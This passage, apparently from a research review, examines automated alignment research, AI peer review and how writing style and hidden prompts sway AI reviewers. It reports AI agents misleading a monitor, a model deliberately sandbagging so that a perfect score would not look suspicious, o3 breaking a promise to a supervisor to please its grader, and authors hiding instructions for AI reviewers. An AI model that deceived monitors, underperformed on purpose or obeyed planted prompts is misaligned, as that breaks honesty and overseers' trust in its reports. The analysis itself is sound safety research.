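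According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes also did not degrade the models' capabilities. But the study's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the study's capability check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to rule out chance unless a drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but if all ten were, and the tests were independent, the probability of every score falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The tests shared their prompts and some of their models, so the true probability is higher, but some real loss still seems likely. Chen and colleagues state plainly that their check only rules out a collapse, but the summary, which is what most people will read, makes its claim without that caveat.

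People did relatively little of the checking. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before the agents started. After that, Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). Since the same model powered the agents, it may miss the same problems they do, and the true rate could be higher. Most of the 39 cases involved repeat runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a method the study reports.

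In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the score probably overstates the quality of its work. Anthropic also sells the models that did all this research, so the results, though impressive, would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated them.

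### Whether people can judge automated alignment research

These studies chose problems whose results could be scored. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers problems without such a score in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks that people may not be able to solve alignment quickly enough by themselves, and that they should try hard to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. In a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he treats whether this can be done safely as basically the key question for solving alignment.

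Evaluation is one of the main difficulties in having AI systems do safety research, since people have to recognise good work. The systems might also sabotage the research, or there might be too little time. Carlsmith proposes starting with empirical research, where experiments give feedback, and using the results to make progress on the conceptual problems. The 2026 studies suggest he was right that empirical research would be easier, but they don't test whether success there helps with the conceptual problems.

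A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* at LessWrong suggests that capability research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people try. Capability research can eventually be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Failed attempts at capability research can also be repeated, but some alignment failures would be permanent. This is a serious objection to relying on automation for alignment research to keep up with capability research. It applies less to the measurable failures that Chen and colleagues worked on, but even there someone had to decide that the benchmarks measured the right thing.

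Another critic argued that developers would train AI systems to win long-term human approval, which would produce work that looks good. The critic thought this would be enough in most fields but would fail in alignment, because nobody can penalise a system for taking over after it has done so. Carlsmith conceded that it would matter if current methods turned out to be inadequate for almost any sophisticated research, but wasn't sure whether the critic meant to include research on AI capabilities. If training for approval can produce a system that makes real discoveries in biology, the critic needs to explain why it wouldn't work for alignment. The impossibility of penalising a system after a takeover is one explanation, but it covers only the part of alignment research that deals with takeover.

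*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (UK AISI, May 2026), argues that agents could produce a compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessment even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, and that a company could deploy a dangerous system because of it. The paper attributes this risk to "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does, so they must measure a proxy such as honesty and argue that it tells them something about the real danger. Deciding which lines of research deserve resources is another such task. The argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it as directly as existing experiments support automation. Still,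 the deception probe shows how easily an error of this kind could go unnoticed.

### Whether models write to please

Another worry is that reinforcement learning teaches models to produce whatever the grader, usually an automated process, will score highly. If this habit carries over to research papers, their prose might be most persuasive where the evidence is weak.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure this habit. Helpfulness and score-seeking produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents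 never described how a model should behave, so a difference between the copies should reflect whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the leadership's.

They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. With a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

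The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. It was much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty could therefore be observed in a test, but depended on what it believed was being scored.

Further experiments used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its behavior changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone. In gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style choice. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

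This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but much weaker evidence about research papers. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and none involved explaining a result to a reader. The evidence that this responsiveness rises during training comes from one run of one model family, without the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

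A more basic problem with extending these results from graders to readers is that someone who reads a preprint gives the model no reward, and in these experiments the model favored the grader over its users. The evidence therefore suggests that models may write whatever their graders liked, rather than whatever readers like. Their papers will please readers only to the extent that the graders had similar tastes. A grader that rewarded careful caveats could even make the papers better.

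The agents' own research provides more direct evidence. In eight of the 1,601 methods (0.5%) that Chen and colleagues examined, the agent tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its proposal. One agent planned to use a forbidden type of training data and noted, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight methods reached the top three. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

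Their method could test the worry properly. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different things about what people want. One copy would learn that graders reward exciting conclusions while users want accurate ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then write up the same disappointing results, and the researchers could compare each paper with the logs.

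## How well AI reviewers judge papers

Detector results suggest that language models wrote about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Whether that weakens peer review depends on how good those reviews are. A reviewer gives authors useful comments, finds errors, and recommends whether to publish. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often tested different tasks.

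### Comments for the authors

The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington, who compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human experts working under good conditions. The experts wrote for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics well to comment on drafts before they go to a journal. The study covers 124 submissions and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. These reviews are probably better than ordinary journal reviews, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

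Opus reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the anonymised manuscript, the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews overall and on whichever of seven aspects, such as methods and framing, applied to the paper. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect.

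In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style because a model judge might simply prefer AI prose. The AI reviews kept their lead. Three former journal editors also compared ten random pairs of reviews, without being told that a model had written one review in each pair, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Those judgments aren't independent, since they cover only ten papers, but even if they counted as only ten tests, chance alone would produce at least nine wins only about 1% of the time.

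*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports complaints that a language model generated the criteria for the comparison and that nearly all the papers were quantitative. The criteria can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 also ranked the reviews overall and the editors mostly agreed with its ranking. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) objects that the editors did not read the papers as closely as authors or dedicated reviewers do. This objection is harder to answer, because someone who has not studied a paper can tell that a review is thorough but not that it missed the main problem.

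King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This check does not detect omissions. The researchers say they did not measure how much the papers improved after revision, or the collective effects of journals switching to AI reviewing.

Other models may not be as accurate. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page of a reviewing tool, reports that 86.2% of GPT-5.2's comments were correct, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79.1% for the lowest-rated. But GPT-5.2's points were more significant on average, scoring 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the top-rated reviewers and 1.30 for the lowest-rated.

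*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at a real conference, AAAI-26. The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft reviews. It wrote 22,977 reviews, all labelled as AI-generated, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. These reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

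The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising issues the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse than the human ones for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

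Respondents knew which review AI had written, and most had expected it to be useful. They were also volunteers, and authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews. Li points out that AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI review point by point, whereas journals usually require this for reviewers' comments. Authors who can skip trivial comments will mind them less.

King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons at medical journals with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them, and gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. Both results can be right, because the first is about the points reviewers raised and the second is about what editors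 thought of the reviews. A review that is clear and looks complete could earn good ratings even if it raised fewer points. Li cites another study that fits this explanation, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

Li concludes that AI reviews are generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers". The AAAI survey, which asked both, is a large exception. A good system now seems to write comments that many authors find at least as useful as human ones, as long as they can ignore some of them.

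### Finding errors

To test whether reviewers find errors, researchers plant some in a paper and count how many the reviews mention. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) cites several controlled experiments in which flawed papers frequently got past human reviewers. In one experiment, 607 human reviewers caught about 27% of the errors, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report on a new preprint.

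The preprint tested 15 models on the papers from that experiment and on trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error and that the models were less likely to have memorised. On average, the models caught between 53% and 99% of the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Two other Claude models judged the answers, but they had to follow a fixed answer key, which limited the room for favouritism. The results call for caution mainly because clinical trials follow strict conventions. A model can use a checklist to see whether the researchers randomised properly and had ethical approval, but no such checklist exists for an experiment on whether a language model is lying.

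Models did less well in other fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial tools on the papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in machine learning and astrophysics papers. Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous AAAI conference, and compared their system with a single prompt. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article in a set of published articles and gave the articles to four models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models on 145 errors in ICLR 2026 submissions.

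| Study | Field | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint reported by Гоменюк | Clinical trials | 53% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Litvak | Psychology | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Machine learning and astrophysics | 57% to 73% of subtle errors for the strongest systems, under 3% of all errors for two open reviewers |
| Biswas and colleagues | Artificial intelligence | 64% for the full system, 43% for a single prompt |
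| Hamroun | Science and medicine | 17.0% to 60.5%, depending on the model |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an added instruction to verify |

These percentages are not comparable across rows, because a detection rate depends on how well the errors were hidden. Models may also easily notice errors that a model planted, which could inflate the AAAI system's detection rate. Comparisons within a row are fairer, and the gaps there are large. The two reviewers that caught almost nothing were open models tuned specifically for reviewing machine learning papers.

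Different systems also miss different errors. Litvak's pooled output from every system caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best system alone. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can find an inserted mistake by comparing it with the rest of the text, but to find an omission it has to know what a sound paper would have included.

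Litvak did not measure false positives, which matter because a reviewer can catch more errors by making more comments. The *CMU Paper Reviewer* page gives figures for three public tools that show this trade-off. The page's own tool makes 4.7 comments per paper with a precision (the share of comments that hold up) of 95.5%, while a rival makes 18.6 with a precision of 57.6%. The page's tool therefore makes about 4.5 good comments and 0.2 bad ones per paper, and the rival makes about 10.7 good and 7.9 bad. The rival would probably score higher on a planted-error test, but an author who had to answer every comment, or an editor who had to decide which ones mattered, might well prefer the page's tool.

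### Recommending a verdict

People are inconsistent judges of whether to accept a paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers, and the 2014 result was similar. A disagreement rate of 23% sounds modest, but it is worse than it looks because both committees rejected most papers. If a is the share that each committee accepts and d is the share they disagree on, then the proportion of one committee's accepted papers that the other would reject is

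d / (2a)

If two committees each accept 23% of papers and disagree on 23%, each would reject half of the papers the other accepts. Committees that picked papers at random at the same rate would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.23 × 0.77), so human decisions are better than chance, but not by much. An AI reviewer that often disagrees with a conference's decisions is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Hamroun tested the four models' verdicts on 200 articles that journals including Nature, Science and Cell had published in 2026. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, but one model was much more lenient than the other three. It made 35 of these recommendations (17.5% of the articles), while the harshest model made one for all 200 articles. The other two models made the remaining 370 of these recommendations, so each must have recommended major revision or rejection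 for at least 85% of the articles.

Hamroun treats the harsh verdicts as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models flag sound papers as flawed. This is a little unfair, because a published article can still have serious flaws, and recommending a major revision doesn't mean calling the paper wrong. But when a model gives all 200 articles the same verdict, an editor can't use that verdict to tell them apart.

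At machine learning conferences, AI reviewers have tended to score papers too generously. At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, they gave AI-generated papers higher scores than human reviewers did. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how verdicts change between versions of a model, cites earlier work in which models scored papers leniently, putting most above the acceptance threshold.

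Changing an AI reviewer's instructions can correct the general level of its scores without making it much better at ranking papers. In one experiment that *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites, researchers added guidance for area chairs to the prompt. The average gap between the model's scores and human ones shrank from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation, which measures how closely the model and the humans agree on the order of papers (1 is perfect agreement), rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. For example, new instructions might lower a model's scores for three papers from 7, 8 and 9 to 4, 5 and 6, but if the middle paper is the best, the model still ranks it second.

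The same model can also give an unchanged paper different scores from one run to the next. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured standard deviations of about 0.5 rating points for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of Gemini on one paper would differ by 1.4 points on average, which is enough to move many papers across an acceptance threshold.

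Still, models' verdicts contain some information. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gave GPT-4o papers from two finance and economics meetings in 2024 and checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 44% higher chance of publication, after accounting for the authors' reputation. All of the score's predictive power came from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition. Its ratings of originality and significance added nothing, even when it had a guide with instructions to weigh importance.

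GPT-4o is an old model, but the AAAI system seems to have had the same weakness. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. In the planted-error test, the system caught 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of significance errors. The stage that assessed significance had found 53%, but some of its findings were left out of the final review.

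### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because of the models and how people use them. Alharbi's low figures come from two older open models, while the 99% on clinical trials comes from a much newer one. Adding one sentence to the instructions also nearly doubled the number of errors that Alharbi's models caught. A conference reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot is unlikely to build a five-stage system, so the 43% that Biswas and colleagues measured for a single prompt is probably a better guide to undisclosed AI reviews than the 64% for their full system.

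King and Worthington's result and Hamroun's could both hold even for the same model, because the tasks were so different. RapidPeer instructs its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, and to be as helpful as possible to an author who is about to revise. A model that can suggest ten improvements to any paper will do very well at this. If asked for a decision, the same model may recommend "major revision" on the basis of those suggestions, even for an article that was already good enough for Nature. This is only a guess about Hamroun's models, and it doesn't explain why models have been lenient at machine learning conferences. The scoring forms there may produce different answers, or the models may differ.

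The result also depends on who judges the reviews. In a planted-error study, the errors are known in advance, so researchers can tell when a review missed one. Editors and AI judges who compare two reviews can only reward what the reviews contain. Authors know their own papers best, but they may prefer the reviewer who asks for less work. King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better on every criterion they measured, but those reviews could still have missed important flaws, particularly ones that the human reviewers also missed.

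### Errors typical of safety research

None of these studies tested whether AI reviewers catch the errors typical of AI safety research. The tests on machine learning papers come closest, but they involved errors such as wrong equations and contradictory results, which differ from a badly chosen measure of deception. In the invented paper about a deception probe, for example, every number was correct, but a necessary comparison was missing.

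Litvak's seven undetected omissions suggest that AI reviewers may find such a flaw hard to detect. But seven errors in psychology papers are weak evidence, and human reviewers may do no better. A direct test would have both models and alignment researchers review pairs of safety papers, one with the crucial control and one without. Without the complete papers, a reviewer that always asked for more controls would get a perfect score.

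*LLM-REVal* (2025) suggests that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rated those papers about as highly as comparable papers proposing new methods. Much safety research shows that a model or a safeguard fails. If the effect is real, a conference that relied on AI scores would reject more of this work than its quality deserves, and readers would see too few papers that break safeguards relative to papers that propose them.

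## How writing style sways AI reviewers

The same study can be written up boldly or cautiously, clearly or clumsily. Reviewers may reasonably give credit for clarity, but the wording shouldn't affect whether they think the experiments support the conclusion. Researchers have studied whether wording changes AI reviewers' verdicts by comparing scores from real conferences and by rewriting papers without changing the science.

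### Scores from real conferences

At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers higher scores than human reviewers did. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such leniency is a preference for AI writing, using more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to decide which papers and reviews were AI-assisted. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

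| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written both with and without AI assistance, but the increase was apparently 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This difference hardly changed when the researchers accounted for differences between research areas.

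However, the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general. This alone could produce a gap. Compared with the ratings in the "other reviews" column, a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would seem 1.38 points too kind to ordinary papers and 2.35 points too kind to AI-assisted ones, despite having no preference for either. GPT-4o came close to this when Sharma and colleagues had it review papers by itself, giving nearly all of them a 6 or 7 whatever their quality.

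A fairer comparison uses reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers with both AI-assisted and human reviews, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher than in the human reviews for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for other papers. The 0.10-point difference between these gaps was not quite statistically significant. The researchers then set aside one human review of each paper, used its rating as a measure of quality to sort the papers into four groups, and found no significant difference in any group.

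Controlling for quality therefore removes most of the apparent favouritism. A small preference is still possible, because the four groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers each, and a separate regression found a significant gap among papers of middling quality. Word frequencies also don't reliably identify whether a single text is AI-assisted, and misclassified papers would make a real difference harder to detect.

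ICML's 2026 experiment avoids some of these problems because the conference assigned its two policies on AI use partly at random. Dudík reports that allowing limited AI help had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions. But the policy also had a limited effect on what reviewers did. Pangram classified 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy, a difference of 15 percentage points. If AI help added a quarter of a point to a review's score, the average would be only about 0.04 points higher under the permissive policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the permissive policy had little effect on scores, but weaker evidence about how AI help affects a single review.

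AI help may change what reviewers write about more than it changes their scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, labelled the topic of each sentence in reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. AI-assisted reviews at ICLR commented much less on originality than reviews from before ChatGPT, while the difference at NeurIPS was small. Other changes at ICLR between those years could explain some of the difference there. The study doesn't show whether AI help affects scores. Wu and colleagues inferred that it has little effect because the topics an AI-assisted review mentioned were almost unrelated to its score, but they calculated this only for AI-assisted reviews, with no other reviews for comparison.

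### The same research in different words

Stronger papers are often better written, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of style and quality using real review scores. They can separate them in an experiment by giving a reviewer two versions of one paper that differ only in style.

In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, once in a more confident tone and once in a more cautious one. It also wrote versions with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and non-native writers, without adding mistakes. Across six reviewing models, the confident versions consistently did better than the cautious ones. The difference between native and non-native style was much smaller and varied by model, which is mildly reassuring for researchers who write in a second language.

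The cautious versions were rather extreme, though, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The models may have penalised heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence. This would still be a problem for AI safety, where a careful author often has to say that a result might hold for only one model or that a test might not measure honesty.

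Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models strengthen or tone down six features of style, one at a time, in 120 ICLR submissions. Five models reviewed the rewritten papers. Toning down a paper's claims to novelty lowered its score by 0.35 points on average, and strengthening them raised it by 0.19. Emphasising the favourable comparisons in the results raised scores by 0.29. Simpler or more sophisticated language made almost no difference. Most of these effects are small. Averaged over all six features, the stronger versions gained 0.16 points and the toned-down ones lost 0.14.

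The effect is larger when a model rewrites the whole paper. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions once each under several sets of instructions, with no person checking the result. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. In some edits, the models added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so part of the increase may be a reward for invented content, which is worse than a reward for good prose.

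*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI reviewer's scores to guide the rewriting of 80 rejected conference papers. Only the abstracts changed, about 3.5% of the text. Ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

These two numbers are averages over only the papers where the rise was statistically significant, about 38% of the total. If the other papers' scores had stayed the same, the averages over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3. Some of the successes were luck, because the researchers counted the best of three rewriting strategies. With a 5% false alarm rate for each, chance alone could produce successes in about 14% of papers. Rewriting was less effective on 20 articles from the journal Nature Communications. It worked on four with Gemini and one with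 GPT-5.4 Mini, which is no more than chance would produce.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a program revised the presentation of more than 500 preprints over several rounds of AI review, leaving their experiments, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results unchanged. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average. For papers with real gaps in their experiments, scores levelled off at about 5 to 5.5, so the evidence still had some effect.

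| Experiment | What changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | One feature of style at a time | +0.16 when strengthened, −0.14 when toned down |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, rewritten once | +0.45 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract only, guided by AI scores | +0.88 or +1.31 in the 38% of papers where it worked |
| Yang and colleagues | Presentation throughout, guided by AI reviews | +1.21 |

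The largest average gain came from repeatedly revising papers in response to AI reviews. Yang and colleagues also tested an ordinary revising agent that was not told to game the reviewer. Its revisions raised scores by 0.90 points with one Claude model and 0.55 with another, more than half of what their own program achieved on the same papers. An honest author who keeps revising until a chatbot has no more criticisms is doing something similar, and could get much of the same gain without intending to.

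Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models remain highly vulnerable to these instructions, while others resist them much better.

### Papers with no research behind them

If presentation can raise the score of a real paper, it might also get a fabricated one through review. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, with invented data and figures. Three older models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers.

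The researchers set two pass marks by having the same models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They chose the first to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate as closely as possible. At that mark, the models accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style of deception. The second mark was slightly lower, at the score where people accepted about half of real papers, and there the models accepted 49% to 82% of the fabricated ones. The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well as real submissions.

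The reviewers sometimes noticed that something was wrong and gave a good score anyway. The most suspicious model, o3, raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, but still gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had doubts about. In a further test on a mix of real and fabricated papers, when researchers told the models to check for fabrication as part of the review, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

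Current models are much better at finding errors, so these acceptance rates shouldn't be applied to them. But if invented data are consistent with each other and with the text, neither an AI nor a human reviewer can detect them without checking something beyond the paper, such as the code. The experiment shows that AI reviewers can be fooled, but it doesn't show that people would have done better, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the two.

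### Whether rewarding style is a fault

Clearer writing does not seem to explain why AI reviewers gave papers higher scores in the experiment with reworded abstracts. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that clarity legitimately matters in a review. But if clarity explained the gains, the score for presentation should have risen the most. Instead, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more, and the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones. Yang and colleagues likewise found that polishing sentences raised scores less than changing how a paper presented its contribution. In one of their cases, an AI reviewer had complained that a paper used only two datasets. The revised version gave a reason for the choice but no new data, and the reviewer then listed the choice as a strength.

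Some of the gain may still be deserved. An author who explains how the work differs from earlier research may correct a reviewer's misunderstanding, and the contribution score should then go up. A higher soundness score is harder to justify when the experiments haven't changed.

*Style over Substance?* cites several studies that found evidence that style sways human reviewers too. The experiments on AI reviewers can't show that people are less easily swayed, because they didn't have people judge the same pairs of papers. Baumann and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bias is more harmful in AI reviewers, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, while people's differing biases partly cancel out when a paper has several reviewers. Wording that raises one model's scores may therefore raise many models' scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues found some support for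 this, since their abstracts also raised scores from models they had not been written for, although less often.

Newer models may be harder to sway, but the evidence is mixed. Of the five AI reviewers that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 barely changed its score when they toned a paper down, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score by about a third of a point. Yet GPT-5.5 was also among the models in *Style over Substance?*, where confident writing consistently did better. Asking for a stricter review lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not reliably make the models less sensitive to style. A conference that wants to use an AI reviewer would have to test the particular model and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

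### When one model writes, polishes and reviews

A favourable review is evidence that a paper is sound only if an unsound paper would have been less likely to get one.

In the invented paper discussed earlier, a probe seems to detect deception but really detects the instruction to lie. Suppose the researcher has a model draft the paper, asks the same model for criticism, and revises until it has no serious objections. A conference reviewer then gives the paper to that model, which recommends acceptance. The apparent agreement between author and reviewer is one model approving its own wording. A model that described the results as "detects deception" in the draft will probably accept that description in the review. The revisions have also removed most of what this model would object to, so its approval is little evidence that the probe works.

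There is some direct evidence that writing style sways AI reviewers more when the rewriter and reviewer come from the same model family. Baumann and colleagues used two GPT models to rewrite papers, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewritten papers more than Claude did. This fits earlier findings that models prefer their own output. It could also mean that GPT reviewers respond more to any rewriting. The researchers could have checked this by having Claude rewrite the papers too.

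Using a model from another company should help, but it won't make the review fully independent. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, and only 0.15 between AI and human scores, which they see as a sign that models share biases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because human scores vary so much that nothing could correlate with them very closely, and the experiment covered only 60 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared GPT-5's scores with the average of each paper's human scores, which is less noisy, and found a correlation of 0.62. GPT-5 was far too generous, with an average score of 6.8 against 4.3 from people, but its scores separated better papers from worse ones fairly well.

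A single AI review can be informative, but a second one probably adds less than a second human review would, because two AI reviews are likely to raise the same points. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of the same paper were, on a scale where 1 means identical, and got 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. Some of the AI reviewers' questions would have suited almost any paper. For example, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers.

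The same model may also help the area chair. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI help in 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025. The chairs evidently didn't just copy a model's verdicts, since they accepted 47% of the papers in one sample, while GPT-4o recommended accepting only 19%. But a chair who relies on a model to summarise the reviews may miss an objection that the model left out.

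Rerunning a paper's experiment is a more independent check than asking another model to review the paper, because better wording can't change what the code produces. But rerunning the experiment would not expose the flaw in the deception probe.

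## AI-written surveys, and how research assistants pass on their claims

Many people learn about a safety result without reading the original paper. They read a survey, which summarises the research on a topic, or ask an AI research assistant, which searches for, reads and summarises sources. Language models now write many of the surveys, and research assistants use those surveys as sources.

### Why surveys are easy to generate, and why their errors spread

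A survey is based on published text, which a model can search and summarise. It requires no experiment, so there are no logs or data for a sceptic to ask for. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) says that a high-quality survey often takes people weeks or even months. Its system writes a survey in about 24 minutes for less than $2. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes about 23 minutes and costs $0.47.

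Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the flood of AI-generated surveys to an attack that disables a server by sending it too many requests. They want research communities to maintain "Dynamic Live Surveys" instead, which would combine automatic updates with human curation and record every change.

An error in a survey can spread further than the same error in an ordinary paper, because later authors often cite the survey in place of the studies it covers. The six human-written surveys from 2025 that Yang and colleagues compared with their system had already collected between 56 and 576 citations each. An author who cites a survey for a finding repeats any mistake the survey made in describing it, and the new citation makes the mistake look better supported. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library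 of Singapore Management University, warns that one unreliable paper can become part of a field's apparent consensus in this way.

### arXiv's rule on surveys

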